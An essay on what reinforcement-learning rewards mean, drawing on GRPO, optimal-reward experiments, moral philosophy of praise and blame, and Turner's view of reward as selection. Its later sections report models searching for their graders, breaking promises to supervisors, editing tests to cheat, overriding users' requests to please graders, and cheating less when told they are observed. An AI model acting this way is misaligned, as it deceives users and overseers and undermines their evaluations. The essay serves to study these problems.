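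Σ π(y | x) × b × ∇ log π(y | x) = b × ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b × ∇ 1 = 0

The gradient of a constant is zero, so the average update moves the model towards a higher expected raw score with or without a baseline.

Rewarding one answer affects the others because their probabilities must add up to one. Suppose the four early answers are the only possible ones, each with a probability of one quarter, and the model has one adjustable setting per answer. Raising a setting makes its answer more likely and the others less likely. The trainer uses the raw scores, without subtracting an average, and a learning rate of 1. Sampling the answer that scored 0.4 raises its setting by 0.3 and lowers each of the others by 0.1. Sampling an answer that scored 0.1 raises its setting by 0.075 and lowers each of the others by 0.025. Averaged over the four possible samples, the settings change by −0.025, −0.025, 0 and +0.05,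 which are in the same proportions as GRPO's advantages. An answer with a positive reward therefore still becomes less likely on average if the others tend to score higher.

GRPO departs slightly from the condition on b, because the group's mean includes the reply's own reward. Before the division by the standard deviation, this only makes the average update smaller, by a quarter in a group of four. The division matters more, because a reply that scores higher than three others with equal scores gets an advantage of +1.73 whether the gap is 0.01 or 10. GRPO therefore partly ignores the size of the differences and doesn't exactly maximize the expected raw score. This still doesn't support the praise view, because the division applies in the same way to every group, regardless of what would be good for the model's character.

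A positive advantage is therefore not a verdict that a reply was good. But a trainer can use GRPO and still insist that the raw score should be an accurate verdict. The two views differ in practice only when the trainer considers changing the raw score.

### When the best reward differs from the aim

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the choice of a reward into a search problem. They were interested in evolution. An animal's fitness depends on reproduction, but animals also find it rewarding to play and explore. Singh and colleagues therefore separated the reward r, which an agent learns from, from the fitness F, which measures how well its whole life went. The *optimal reward* for an agent is

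r* = the r that maximizes E[F(h)]

where h is the history of the agent's life when it learns from r, and the average E covers the environments it might find itself in. To find r*, a designer tries out each candidate reward, lets the agent learn from it, scores the resulting life by F and keeps the reward with the best average. If F stands for the trainer's own standard, this is the praise view as a formula. The trainer assigns whatever reward leads the learner to do best.

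Under the formula, r* can be the same as the trainer's standard. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, investigated when the two differ. In one experiment, a simulated bird lives on a nine-square grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can plan any number of steps ahead, but it sees the worm only when standing on the same square, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked.

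Sorg and colleagues first gave the bird the designer's own standard as its reward, which was 1 for eating a worm and 0 for everything else. Then they searched for a better reward by combining the worm with a bonus for novelty. The bonus was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action on the same square and in the same condition. An action repeated immediately earns nothing, and one last taken ten steps ago earns 0.9. The best combination gave a weight of 0.147 to the worm and 0.989 to novelty. These are the averages over 200 trials of 200,000 steps each:

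| Bird | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from the designer's own standard | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | about 1,200 |
| Learns from the best reward found | 0.0745 | about 14,900 |
| Can keep track of where the worm might be | 0.1153 | about 23,100 |

The bird with the accurate reward did far worse than one that moved at random, probably because it kept returning to a corridor where it had once found food, while the new worm lay in another. The novelty bonus made the bird that received it go around all three corridors. A visit to an empty corridor has no value by the designer's standard, yet the best reward function gives a high reward for it if the bird hasn't been there recently. The bird with the bonus ate about 65% as many worms as the last bird in the table, which needed no bonus because it could remember where it had looked.

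In another experiment the bird could see the worm from anywhere but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. A bird that could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach any worm, did as well as possible when rewarded by the designer's own standard, and one that couldn't plan at all acted randomly whatever its reward. For birds with planning limits in between, the novelty bonus helped, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a learner without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's standard.

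The case for accurate rewards therefore applies only to a learner that comes close to maximizing whatever reward it gets. But *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, a later work on finding such rewards automatically, notes that in practice every reinforcement-learning agent is limited in computation, data or what it can represent. A trainer also cannot always withdraw a helpful bonus later. The forgetful bird needs its novelty bonus for life because it never acquires a memory.

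The earlier experiments by Singh and colleagues show both how much a well-chosen reward can help and how easily a trainer could choose the wrong one. In one, food is in one corner of a grid and water in another. Fitness goes up by one for every step on which the agent isn't hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every one that beat the best reward based on fitness alone included a penalty for thirst. The best gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, a thirst penalty of 0.04. Only a narrow range of penalties around that value did well. Under some of the other rewards, the agent was thirsty far less often, but it spent so long drinking that it ate too little.

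These agents pursued the means and neglected the end, as Sutton and Barto feared a chess program would. The experiment suggests that their advice against rewarding the means is too strict for a limited learner, but that a trainer who does reward the means needs to get the size of the bonus about right.

The other experiment involved food in boxes. In one version, no food appeared until halfway through the agent's life of 20,000 steps, so nothing it did in the first 10,000 steps could affect its fitness. A reward that measured fitness alone would have been the same for all those steps. The best reward encouraged opening boxes from the start, so an agent with that reward could use the food as soon as it appeared. An agent with the best reward based on fitness alone had to start learning then that boxes contain food.

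These agents are tiny, so their designers could try thousands of rewards. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* observes that this exhaustive search does not scale. With a language model, each candidate reward would require its own training run. A trainer may not have to start afresh each time, though. Sorg and colleagues took a simulated bird that had trouble predicting what would happen in certain places, and found rewards that penalized it for going there. They rounded off the best weights and used the same reward in two different worlds. In one, a dark room confused the bird about where it was, and in the other, a giant fan blew it backwards. The bird ate 0.0896 worms per step in the first world, where the best possible was about 0.0903, and 0.0801 in the second, where the best possible was about 0.0826. With the designer's own standard as the reward, it ate 0.0138 and 0.0335. Sorg and colleagues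 call this evidence preliminary, and their setting is very different from training a language model to be honest.

The praise view still needs verdicts, because every result here depends on F. The novelty bonus counts as a good reward only because the bird ate more worms, and without an accurate standard nobody could tell which effects were worth having. But the praise view puts the verdict in the evaluation of the trained model rather than in the training reward. The verdict view originally claimed that the training reward itself should measure how good each output was, which is false for some limited learners.

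### Praise that depends on a secret

A trainer who chooses praise for its effects will sometimes praise outputs that they don't think deserve it. Among people, this seems to work only as long as the person praised doesn't find out. Smart openly acknowledged the dishonesty. He thought a utilitarian may need to hide real approval, and perhaps even praise acts without approving of them. In a society governed by magical taboos, a utilitarian might use praise and blame to strengthen the taboos if the likely alternative was moral anarchy.

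Sidgwick had followed similar reasoning to a more general conclusion. He argued that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others. Most people reject this idea, and he thought it useful that they do, because believing that secrecy can excuse an act would encourage people to hide their wrongdoing. So he concluded that utilitarians should keep this part of their doctrine secret too. His example was rebellion. Some rebellions are necessary, but if public opinion didn't condemn rebels, people would rebel without good cause. It may therefore be best for one person to rebel and for everybody else to blame him. A utilitarian who understands this can't sincerely join in the blame, but may decide not to discourage it.

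Bernard Williams, in his half of the book he wrote with Smart, argued that choosing praise and blame for their effects makes the practice unstable. Blame that people think is unfair has little effect on them, or the opposite of the intended one, and when they ask whether it is fair, they can't just be asking whether it will work. If those who blame privately think fairness is only a matter of what works, they have to hide this, and the practice depends on widespread ignorance of its real nature. Williams also found it hard to see how someone who accepts the theory could blame himself while knowing that he was doing it only for the effect.

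A defender of the praise view can answer that a training reward doesn't work through the learner's beliefs. The software multiplies the gradient by the advantage whether or not the model would think the reward fair, and the bird did better with its novelty bonus without having any opinion of it. This reply is right about the basic mechanism, but it gives up part of the comparison with praise, because praise that works regardless of what the recipient makes of it is quite unlike the kind Williams described. The reply is also weaker for language models than for simulated birds. A language model may have read a good deal about how developers train models, and it may reason about a reward before answering, which could change its replies and therefore what it learns.

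A better answer is that much of the praise people choose for its effects doesn't depend on secrecy. A piano teacher can truthfully tell a beginner that a performance was very good for a second lesson. Everyone can know that the rescuer gets his medal for courage and that it would have been better if Hitler had drowned. Ma and colleagues published their penalty for submitting nothing, along with the reason for it. A trainer needs secrecy only when they want the recipient, or anyone else, to take the praise for a verdict that the trainer doesn't believe. A trainer could avoid this by using only rewards that would still work if the model, its users and its regulators knew the reasons for them. That would rule out something like Smart's support for the taboos but allow partial credit and bonuses for novelty.

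Sidgwick answered that his paradoxes would disappear in a community of enlightened utilitarians, where everybody acted on the same principles and knew that everybody else did. Adults sometimes have a similar arrangement with a coach, asking for harsher criticism than their play deserves because they know it makes them practise. But this requires the learner to share the teacher's aims already, and a trainer who could count on a model to share them would have much less need to train it.

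Parfit gave a different defence of theories that recommend their own concealment. He argued that whether a theory is true is a separate question from whether it would be good for people to believe it. Similarly, a reward might be the best one for a model even if announcing the reason for it would spoil its effect. But he warned that concealment is dangerous, because people who made themselves believe something useful and then forgot why would have no reason to reconsider when circumstances changed. He suggested that a few people should keep the evidence.

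If a developer records only rewards chosen for their effects, somebody might later use those records to judge the model, or to train another one, and mistake encouragement for a measure of quality. Storing an accurate score next to each reward would prevent this, though open-ended replies might need a second round of grading. In the foraging experiments this took almost no extra work, since the designers were already counting worms.

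## Whether a model in training can be praised or blamed

Sidgwick and Smart were writing about praise for people. A critic can object that a model is the wrong kind of thing to praise:

1. Only a responsible agent can receive praise.
2. A model in training is not a responsible agent.
3. Therefore, a training reward is not praise.

A *responsible agent* is someone whom others can reasonably hold to account for what they do. Three everyday cases help to test the premises. A dog comes when its owner calls, and she says "good dog" and gives it a biscuit. A three-year-old shares her crayons because her father told her to, and he tells her that was kind. A learning thermostat starts heating the house earlier after someone has turned it up at six every morning for a week. All three change in response to feedback, as a model does. But nobody would say that turning up a thermostat is blaming it for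 the cold, and only the child seems to be on the way to becoming a responsible agent.

### Praise for an apple

In one ordinary sense of "praise", the first premise is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* notes that people often praise buildings, works of art and loyal pets, although they couldn't blame them. Smart (1961), in *Free-Will, Praise and Blame*, distinguished two senses of the word. In the first, praise is a kind of grading. A grocer who calls an apple crisp and sweet is praising it in this sense, and he can grade a mealy apple lower without holding either apple responsible for its taste. In the second, praise is the opposite of blame and credits somebody for acting well.

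A trainer can grade a model, but this defence keeps the word "praise" while giving up the praise view, because a grade states how good something is, which is what a reward does on the verdict view. Smart thought the main function of praise was "to tell people what people are like", and Telech takes him to mean a grade given in public, like a judge holding up a scorecard at a competition. A training reward serves this function badly because hardly anyone sees it and it concerns a single reply, while a benchmark score after training serves it much better.

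Praise that works as a grade also encourages people, because people like good grades. A benchmark score doesn't change a model, so a model can be graded without being encouraged. A training reward does change the model, even if nobody learns what the reward was.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if blame is only useful criticism, a cruel person deserves it in the same way as a cracked mug. Pointing out the crack is useful, but the mug isn't blameworthy. This is a serious objection to a theory of how people should treat each other, though a model in training may in fact be like the mug, in that criticizing its faults is useful even if it isn't to blame for them.

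### What the trainer would have to do

The critic's argument is about praise as the opposite of blame. Telech surveys several accounts of what such praise is, and most of them raise problems for the praise view regardless of what the model is like.

On one account, praising someone means judging them praiseworthy. A trainer might judge a model praiseworthy, but a program that returns a 1 when code passes its tests makes no such judgment. Telech doubts that the judgment is enough for praise even among people, since Satan could judge that Alicia did the right thing for the right reasons when she helped an asylum seeker, and still think her a fool for it.

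If praise is instead a feeling, such as gratitude or approval, then software that scores a model's replies isn't praising any of them. But an engineer who reads one of the model's proofs and admires it is praising the model, whatever reward the software gave.

T. M. Scanlon thinks of a relationship as a set of intentions and expectations, and of blame as a change in them. For example, someone who blames a friend may stop intending to confide in him. If the theory is extended to praise, praise would be a change for the better. Developers do something like this when they let a model with a good record work under less supervision, but that decision is separate from the reward.

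The account closest to the praise view treats praise as an action that benefits the recipient, usually done for a purpose. Telech worries that this account doesn't distinguish praise from other rewards. Someone who returns a lost pet only for the money is entitled to the money, but the owner needn't think well of him. A training reward looks more like that payment than like Cleo's kind words to Alicia. A dog wants its biscuit, but a high reward only makes a model more likely to repeat what it did, and it is unclear whether that benefits the model.

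Finally, praise may be a form of communication. In *Praise as Moral Address*, Telech discusses theorists who think that praise and blame both address demands to people. He thinks praise is instead an invitation to the person praised to join the praiser in valuing what that person did. Praise that never reaches the person can still be praise, just as an unsent email still has an addressee. But the email contains a message, while a reward of 0.66 doesn't identify anything in the reply for the model to value.

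So the critic's conclusion is mostly right, though it depends little on the second premise. A defender of the praise view can accept this and still recommend choosing rewards for their effects, as people do when they train dogs. But the defender can no longer assume that rewards will affect a model as praise affects people. For example, even if praising effort makes children more persistent, rewarding long attempts may not do the same for a model.

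### Taking part and managing

The second premise, that a model in training is not a responsible agent, still bears on whether an undeserved reward could wrong the model. The classic discussion of what responsibility involves is Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*.

If a man steps on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he was trying to help you or didn't care that you existed, but in the second case you will feel a resentment that you won't feel in the first. Strawson called feelings like resentment and gratitude *reactive attitudes* because they are reactions to other people's goodwill, ill will or indifference. If you are open to having these feelings towards someone, you take a *participant* attitude to them. If you take an *objective* attitude instead, you see them as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". You can still fear them, pity them and even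 love them in some ways, but you can't resent them, be grateful to them or forgive them. You can talk to them, but you can only pretend to reason with them.

Strawson used this contrast to sort excuses. "He didn't know" removes resentment about one act but leaves the man as responsible as anyone else. "He's only a child" is a reason to suspend the usual attitudes towards the agent himself. Suppose a model has told a user that antibiotics cure colds. A developer could say that the model relied on a bad source, which is an excuse of the first sort. But in practice, a developer in the middle of training mostly takes the objective attitude and wants to know which reward would stop the model from making the same mistake again.

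Taking the objective attitude towards a model while training it doesn't show that the model isn't responsible. Strawson observed that people can take this attitude towards normal adults too, to help them decide on a policy, out of curiosity, or to escape the strains of involvement. Training someone is also compatible with holding them responsible, as when a football coach gets angry with the players. The second premise therefore has to rest on what the model can do, not on the fact that somebody is training it.

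In Strawson's examples, people suspend their reactive attitudes towards someone who lives in a world of delusion, whose behaviour makes no sense in terms of conscious purposes, or who is incapable of guilt or a sense of obligation. A thermostat has no purposes, and a dog has purposes but probably doesn't feel obliged to come when its owner calls. A language model that has only learned to predict text can continue a saint's diary or a swindler's letter equally well, so it has no settled will of its own to resent. After further training, a model may keep to one character, explain its aims and apologize for its mistakes, but its words can't establish whether anything like guilt lies behind the apology.

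Training comes between these stages, and Strawson's remarks on young children fit it better than his main contrast does. He thought parents can't take either attitude in a pure form, because a child is not yet capable of the full range of moral attitudes but is becoming so. Their treatment of the child is a compromise that keeps shifting towards the participant attitude, as "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances".

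Psychological research supports the idea that responsibility develops piece by piece. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) cite evidence that three-year-olds already distinguish moral rules from conventions. Yet children of that age often blame accidental and deliberate harm equally, according to a review by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*. They may do this even when they understand the difference, perhaps because they think people should be more careful. It would be misleading to say simply that a three-year-old is or isn't a responsible agent, and the same could turn out to be true of a model.

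The comparison with children has limits. Parents know from long experience that most children grow up, but nobody has comparable grounds for expecting the same of a model. A developer can also reverse a model's development by reloading last week's weights.

### Quality of will

Strawson's reactive attitudes respond to the quality of a person's will. Arpaly and Scanlon hold related views. Arpaly thinks a donor moved by compassion deserves praise that a donor following an accountant's advice does not, and Scanlon thinks an act damages a relationship because of the attitudes it displays. According to Telech, many such theories make praise harder to deserve than blame. In these theories, a person can deserve blame for doing something they know to be wrong even if they were indifferent to its wrongness, but to deserve praise they must have been moved by what was good or right about the act.

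If this is correct, the size of a training update is a poor match for what a model could deserve, because the update shrinks as the model's claim to praise improves. In the earlier example, a model that rarely corrected users with reasons got an advantage of +0.55 when it did. Those first good replies may have been little more than lucky samples. Later the model gave such replies 80% of the time, and someone might argue that it had acquired something like a concern to inform people. By then the same reply had an advantage of only +0.10.

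People behave a little like this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that minimally decent behaviour often seems insufficient for praise. Few patients, for example, compliment a doctor for not lying. But a doctor doesn't become less honest or less admirable because patients have stopped remarking on her honesty.

Quality-of-will theories leave some room for praising a model. On Arpaly's account, a three-year-old with no moral theory may deserve praise for comforting a crying friend, and perhaps a dog may too. To deserve praise, a model would have to be responding to the user's need for the truth, and not just to features of text that had scored well. Early in training, there is little reason to believe that it is. Better evidence could come after training, from unfamiliar cases where responding to the user's need would lead to a different reply than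 responding to those features.

### Praise in advance

The critic assumes that responsibility comes first and praise follows. Bernard Williams, who had attacked Smart's account of blame, later argued that blame can also come first. He called such blame *proleptic*, meaning that it treats something as already true and may help to make it true. Suppose a man neglects his friends and sees no reason to stop. Blaming him treats him as if he had a reason, and if he wants the respect of people he respects, that wish may give him one.

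The philosopher Victoria McGeer has developed this idea into a general account, which argues that people acquire and keep the capacity to respond to moral reasons partly because others hold them responsible. McGeer (2014) also reads Strawson's defence of responsibility as consequentialist, meaning that it rests partly on the effects of the practice. This is surprising, because one side in Strawson's lecture complains that good effects are not even the right sort of basis for blame. If McGeer is right, the participant attitude is compatible with the concern with effects, since holding people responsible may do them good precisely because it isn't just a way of managing them.

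The father's remark about the crayons is proleptic praise. His daughter shared them because he told her to, so calling her "kind" was generous. But she may come to think of herself as someone who shares, and then start sharing for her friends' sake. The first premise is too strict here. She only needs to be able to recognize his approval, care about it, and eventually understand what he approved of. The dog meets only the first two conditions, and the thermostat meets none.

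A training reward doesn't work the way Williams described, because the update changes the weights whether or not the model wants anybody's respect. Rewards might still help to produce a responsible agent, but they don't address the model. Words are a better candidate for proleptic praise. A model can read "that was considerate" in a conversation, though this would affect only that conversation unless the developer later used it for training. A developer could also train the model on texts that describe it as honest. This might have a lasting effect, but the description would be false until the training made the model honest.

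### Penalties and punishments

A negative reward raises the corresponding question about blame. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished punishments such as prison sentences, which condemn the person punished, from mere penalties such as parking tickets, which a driver can pay and forget. *Punishment as Language* quotes his definition of punishment as a conventional device for expressing resentment, indignation and disapproval.

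Ma and colleagues' reward of −1.5 for submitting no proof is a penalty rather than a punishment, since it doesn't express indignation. Their reward of −2 or lower for a proof that assumes what it should prove looks more like a punishment, because people do condemn that sort of cheating. But the software treats both numbers the same way, and the trainer and model share no convention by which −2 expresses condemnation and −1.5 expresses a request to try.

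Course notes from Pomona College point out that Feinberg's line is blurred even for people, since some fines express resentment, such as those for dangerous speeding or for parking in a space reserved for disabled drivers. These fines differ from others in the attitudes that surround them. A developer who announces that deception gets the lowest reward because it is wrong might similarly be expressing condemnation, but to the public rather than to the model.

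A negative reward isn't always a penalty, because its effect can depend on how other attempts scored. Under GRPO, if three attempts get −2 for cheating and a fourth gets −1.5 for submitting nothing, the fourth becomes more likely because its reward is above the group's average.

### One score for several judgments

People who rate outputs may be praising, blaming or giving a verdict without knowing which. In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) found that these kinds of judgment depend on different facts. He begins with two drunk drivers in Massachusetts who both lose control on an icy road. One hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine. The other kills a child and faces at least two and a half years in prison. Their actions seem equally wrong, but few people would want to give them the same sentence.

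In Cushman's experiments, volunteers on a website read short stories. In one, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Cushman varied whether she wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she believed that the welding would burn it, and whether it did. Combining these facts in eight ways across eight stories gave 64 scenarios. Each volunteer read eight of them, covering every story and every combination once, and answered the same question each time on a seven-point scale. Each question was answered by 160 volunteers. The table gives the share of the variation in average ratings that each fact explained.

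| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the agent deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment should there be? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Whether the partner got burned barely affected how wrong people thought Jenny's behaviour was, but it affected blame and punishment much more. In another experiment somebody always got hurt, though sometimes from another cause, such as the partner picking up a different piece of hot metal. Whether the agent had caused the injury explained 56% of the variation in blame and only 6% of the variation in wrongness.

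In the last experiment, a runner sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, falsely believing that the rival is fatally allergic to them. In one version nothing happens. In the other, the rival dies of an allergy to hazelnuts that were already in the salad. The runner did the same thing in both, but 34.5% of people gave him no prison time when the rival died, compared with 19.5% when the rival lived. In a second sample the figures were 45% and 16%. Cushman proposed that people look for the cause of a harmful outcome, and once they find that the runner didn't cause the death, some never consider what he was trying to do. He based this on a single pair of stories and asked for tests with others.

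Kupfer and colleagues report that later researchers give negligence a larger role. When harm is severe, people infer that whoever caused it was careless, although outcomes also affect punishment directly. People blame someone much less for a bad result outside their control, but they don't reduce praise in the same way when a good result was outside the person's control. They do praise help more when it comes from altruism than when it serves the helper.

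This is a reason to be careful about asking raters how good a reply was. Suppose they compare the reply that took a misprinted drug dose from a good guideline with a reckless guess that happens to be right. Raters will choose the first if they judge the conduct and the second if they judge the result. If they split evenly, a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to this comparison gives the two replies the same score, even though no rater thought they were equally good. A small change in the wording of the question might lead most raters to favor one reply or the other.

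Cushman's percentages don't transfer directly to raters, because his volunteers were judging people and knew from the stories what those people believed and wanted. Someone rating a model's reply has to guess whether any care went into it. If they guess from the result, a bad outcome can lower the score twice, once for itself and once for the carelessness they infer from it.

A trainer could ask raters separately whether the reply was correct, whether it used the available information well, and how much harm it would do, and then decide how much each answer should count. Disagreements between raters would at least be easier to interpret. But Cushman put his questions to different people, so his results don't show that a single rater would keep the answers separate.

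## The view that a reward only selects behaviour

The training software only multiplies by a rater's score, whatever the rater means by it. On the selection view, a reward is only this multiplier and carries no message to the model.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, defended this view with two claims. He predicted that models trained by reinforcement learning will not come to value reward for its own sake as their main goal. He also observed that most practitioners treat a reward as a statement of how good a state or an action is, and he thinks they should treat it as a tool for building particular habits of thought. He later added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE.

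### Strengthening whatever came before

Turner's main example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led the person to the pizza, such as "my friends will be fun to see" or "the pizza shop is nearby". None of these thoughts is about reward. If the person had instead gone out thinking about how the pizza would stimulate their reward circuitry, the reward would have strengthened that thought and made them a little more motivated by reward.

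Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, compares reinforcement learning to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the rest. Ringer thinks this is more accurate than the explanation people often give, that it is like giving a dog a biscuit when it sits. The breeding eventually produces dogs that sit on command, though no dog ever got a biscuit.

The update rule makes this view plausible, because the software can apply the reward after the model has finished replying, without putting the number into the model's input. In the simplest case, there is no baseline and every reward is 1 or 0. A reply that scores 0 leaves the weights unchanged, while one that scores 1 changes them exactly as if the developer had added it to a set of examples for the model to imitate. The reward here only determines which of the model's own replies go into the set. The model isn't given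 the reasons for the selection, so two trainers who assign the same numbers, one as verdicts and the other as encouragement, will produce the same model.

The comparison with breeding is misleading in one respect. A dog's genes stay the same whether or not it sits, so the breeder can only choose between dogs. A training update changes the model that produced the reply, and the direction of the change depends on how the model produced it. This is closer to a dog forming a habit, and Turner's description of strengthening the processes behind an action fits it better than breeding does.

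The selection view also explains failures that look strange if a model is pursuing its reward. Ringer discusses an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. The agent still ran to the right in later tests when the coin was on the left. This is *misgeneralization*, which means behaving as intended in training but carrying a different disposition into new cases. Running to the coin and running to the right had earned the same rewards during training, so the rewards could not favour one over the other.

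The mechanism gives less support to the claim that a reward doesn't express how good something is. A number's meaning depends on how people produce it and what they use it for. When a proof checker returns a 1, that 1 is a true or false report that the proof is valid, even if the software then uses it only as a multiplier. The update rule shows that the model doesn't receive the judgment, and CoinRun shows that an accurate judgment can still teach the wrong thing, but neither shows that the trainer made no judgment.

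### Whether a model can come to aim at reward

People who reject Turner's prediction often argue that training selects for high reward and so will eventually produce a model that seeks reward. Turner replied that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people whose main goal is to spread their genes. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward.

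He added that a capable agent may have a reason to avoid its reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Once the robot understands the button, it could press the button itself, but doing so would gradually train it to press the button instead of putting rubbish in the bin. If the robot cares about getting rubbish into bins, it will therefore leave the button alone.

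These arguments don't cover every system. Some algorithms choose actions by predicting reward. AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, searches for the moves most likely to lead to a win, which earns its reward. Policy-gradient training can also produce something similar inside a network. Imagine a machine with two levers, only one of which pays out. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever, and if the owner moves the payout to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one until further training changes its weights. Now suppose the same update rule trains a network that has a memory and receives its past payouts as input, and the owner moves the payout from time to time during training. This network can learn to pursue the payout by switching levers after a few failures, and it will keep doing so after training has stopped.

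The second network can do this because it receives its payouts as input. A language model in training usually doesn't receive its rewards as input, though a model that runs tests on its own code and reads the results gets something close to its reward.

A system can also pursue a high score without valuing it. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a reply that accepts both of Turner's claims, describes a hypothetical case in which aliens train a captive human to predict alien text. After each wrong answer, they operate on the captive's brain to make the right answer more likely. If they leave the answer key in view, the captive may copy from it to avoid surgery, even though he doesn't care about the score itself.

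According to the same essay, researchers do pursue reward, because they design and keep the methods that score well. But reward need not be the model's target too. A breeder who cares only about winning ribbons may still end up with dogs that care about sheep. However, if methods that plan for reward score best, researchers will adopt them, and Turner's arguments will apply to fewer systems.

Turner has since given up one of his arguments, that rewards will strengthen other thoughts first because an agent hasn't yet learned about reward early in training. A language model has already learned about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about them from the start.

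### Models that reason about their graders

OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found many such thoughts in o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They studied a stretch of reinforcement learning before any safety training. When o3 was tested on whether it would behave well, the share of samples in which it remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no tests of this kind. It also reasoned more about reward in general and searched its files more often for the program that would grade it. In one test, reasoning about grading and oversight became steadily more common while the total length of its reasoning stayed about the same.

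A model can reason about a grader without acting on its conclusions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed about the grader and observed how they behaved. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code, and users or company leaders who prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy then leans towards the style it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader. The documents had to cover both parties because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may assume that users like it too. They first tried the method on models trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, though it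 often failed for the model trained to please users.

They then applied it to honesty. In one task, the model can finish a coding job only with a certain editing tool, but to get the access it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table gives the share of attempts in which two versions of o3, from early and late in the same training run, broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leaders want honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leaders want finishing |
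|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Whether the late version kept its word depended largely on what it believed about the grader. Learning to cheat also seems to make a model's behaviour depend more on such beliefs. Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to cheat by editing its tests. On short programming tasks, beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's coding style by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shifts were only 2 and 15 points. Most of the tasks were short, and the o3 results come from a single training run.

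Models may also take account of graders without mentioning them. In June 2026 Anthropic reported on a version of its model Claude Mythos 5. Its researchers used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short written descriptions, and checked the results with a second method. In some coding environments they often found awareness of a grader that the model almost never put into words. This awareness became more common over training, and was usually just a passive belief that the work would be graded. When the researchers suppressed the corresponding activity, the model less often flagged small decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct or announced that it had followed instructions. Its reward also fell, though the solutions themselves seemed to change little.

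The evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning creates this awareness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Mythos 5.1 reports that the model already mentioned a grader in most long coding episodes when reinforcement learning began, and that the rate changed little afterwards. In environments meant to train good conduct, the rate was about 5% at the end of training.

These findings count against a strict version of the selection view, in which a model cannot learn the goal of getting more reward because it never sees the reward. Ringer thought this obvious. A student can write to please an examiner without ever seeing the marks, and the late version of o3 did something similar when new documents about the grader changed its conduct without any new rewards. The findings are still consistent with Turner's account of the mechanism, since rewards would strengthen any reasoning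 that leads to a high score, including reasoning about graders.

### What would show that a model values reward

Some people have cited reward hacking as evidence against Turner. He replied that the term covers two kinds of behaviour. A model might try to raise the reward itself, for example by rewriting the reward function to always return the maximum. Or it might find an unintended way to meet the stated requirements, such as writing the expected test answers into its code. Nearly all observed reward hacking is of the second kind, and a model could do it while caring only about passing the tests. Turner doesn't think a model's written reasoning settles the matter either. A model that writes about getting a higher reward may be using a loose phrase for doing well, repeating what it has read about AI, or seeking reward for some further purpose.

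Turner proposes a test in which a model must either raise its reward signal and leave the task undone, or finish the task without raising the signal. He would change his mind if a model chose the first option more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the signal. The model would have to come from ordinary training, without instructions or demonstrations that encouraged it to maximize reward. He considers this result more likely than he did in 2022 but still predicts that it won't happen spontaneously.

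The broken promises don't meet this standard, because a model that broke its promise did so to finish the task. Another test by Højmark and colleagues comes closer. A user asks for an odd number, but data attached to the request shows that a grader rewards even numbers. In a transcript they chose as an example, a late version of o3 disregards the user's request to satisfy the grader. In their tests for reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 acted to satisfy the grader in 39% to 42% of cases. That is well short of 70%, and a model that answers with an even number hasn't tampered with its score.

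Motives are hard to read even when behaviour changes sharply. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that invited cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt included a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 may have been trying to look good to whoever was measuring, or it may have taken the statement as a hint that cheating was unwelcome.

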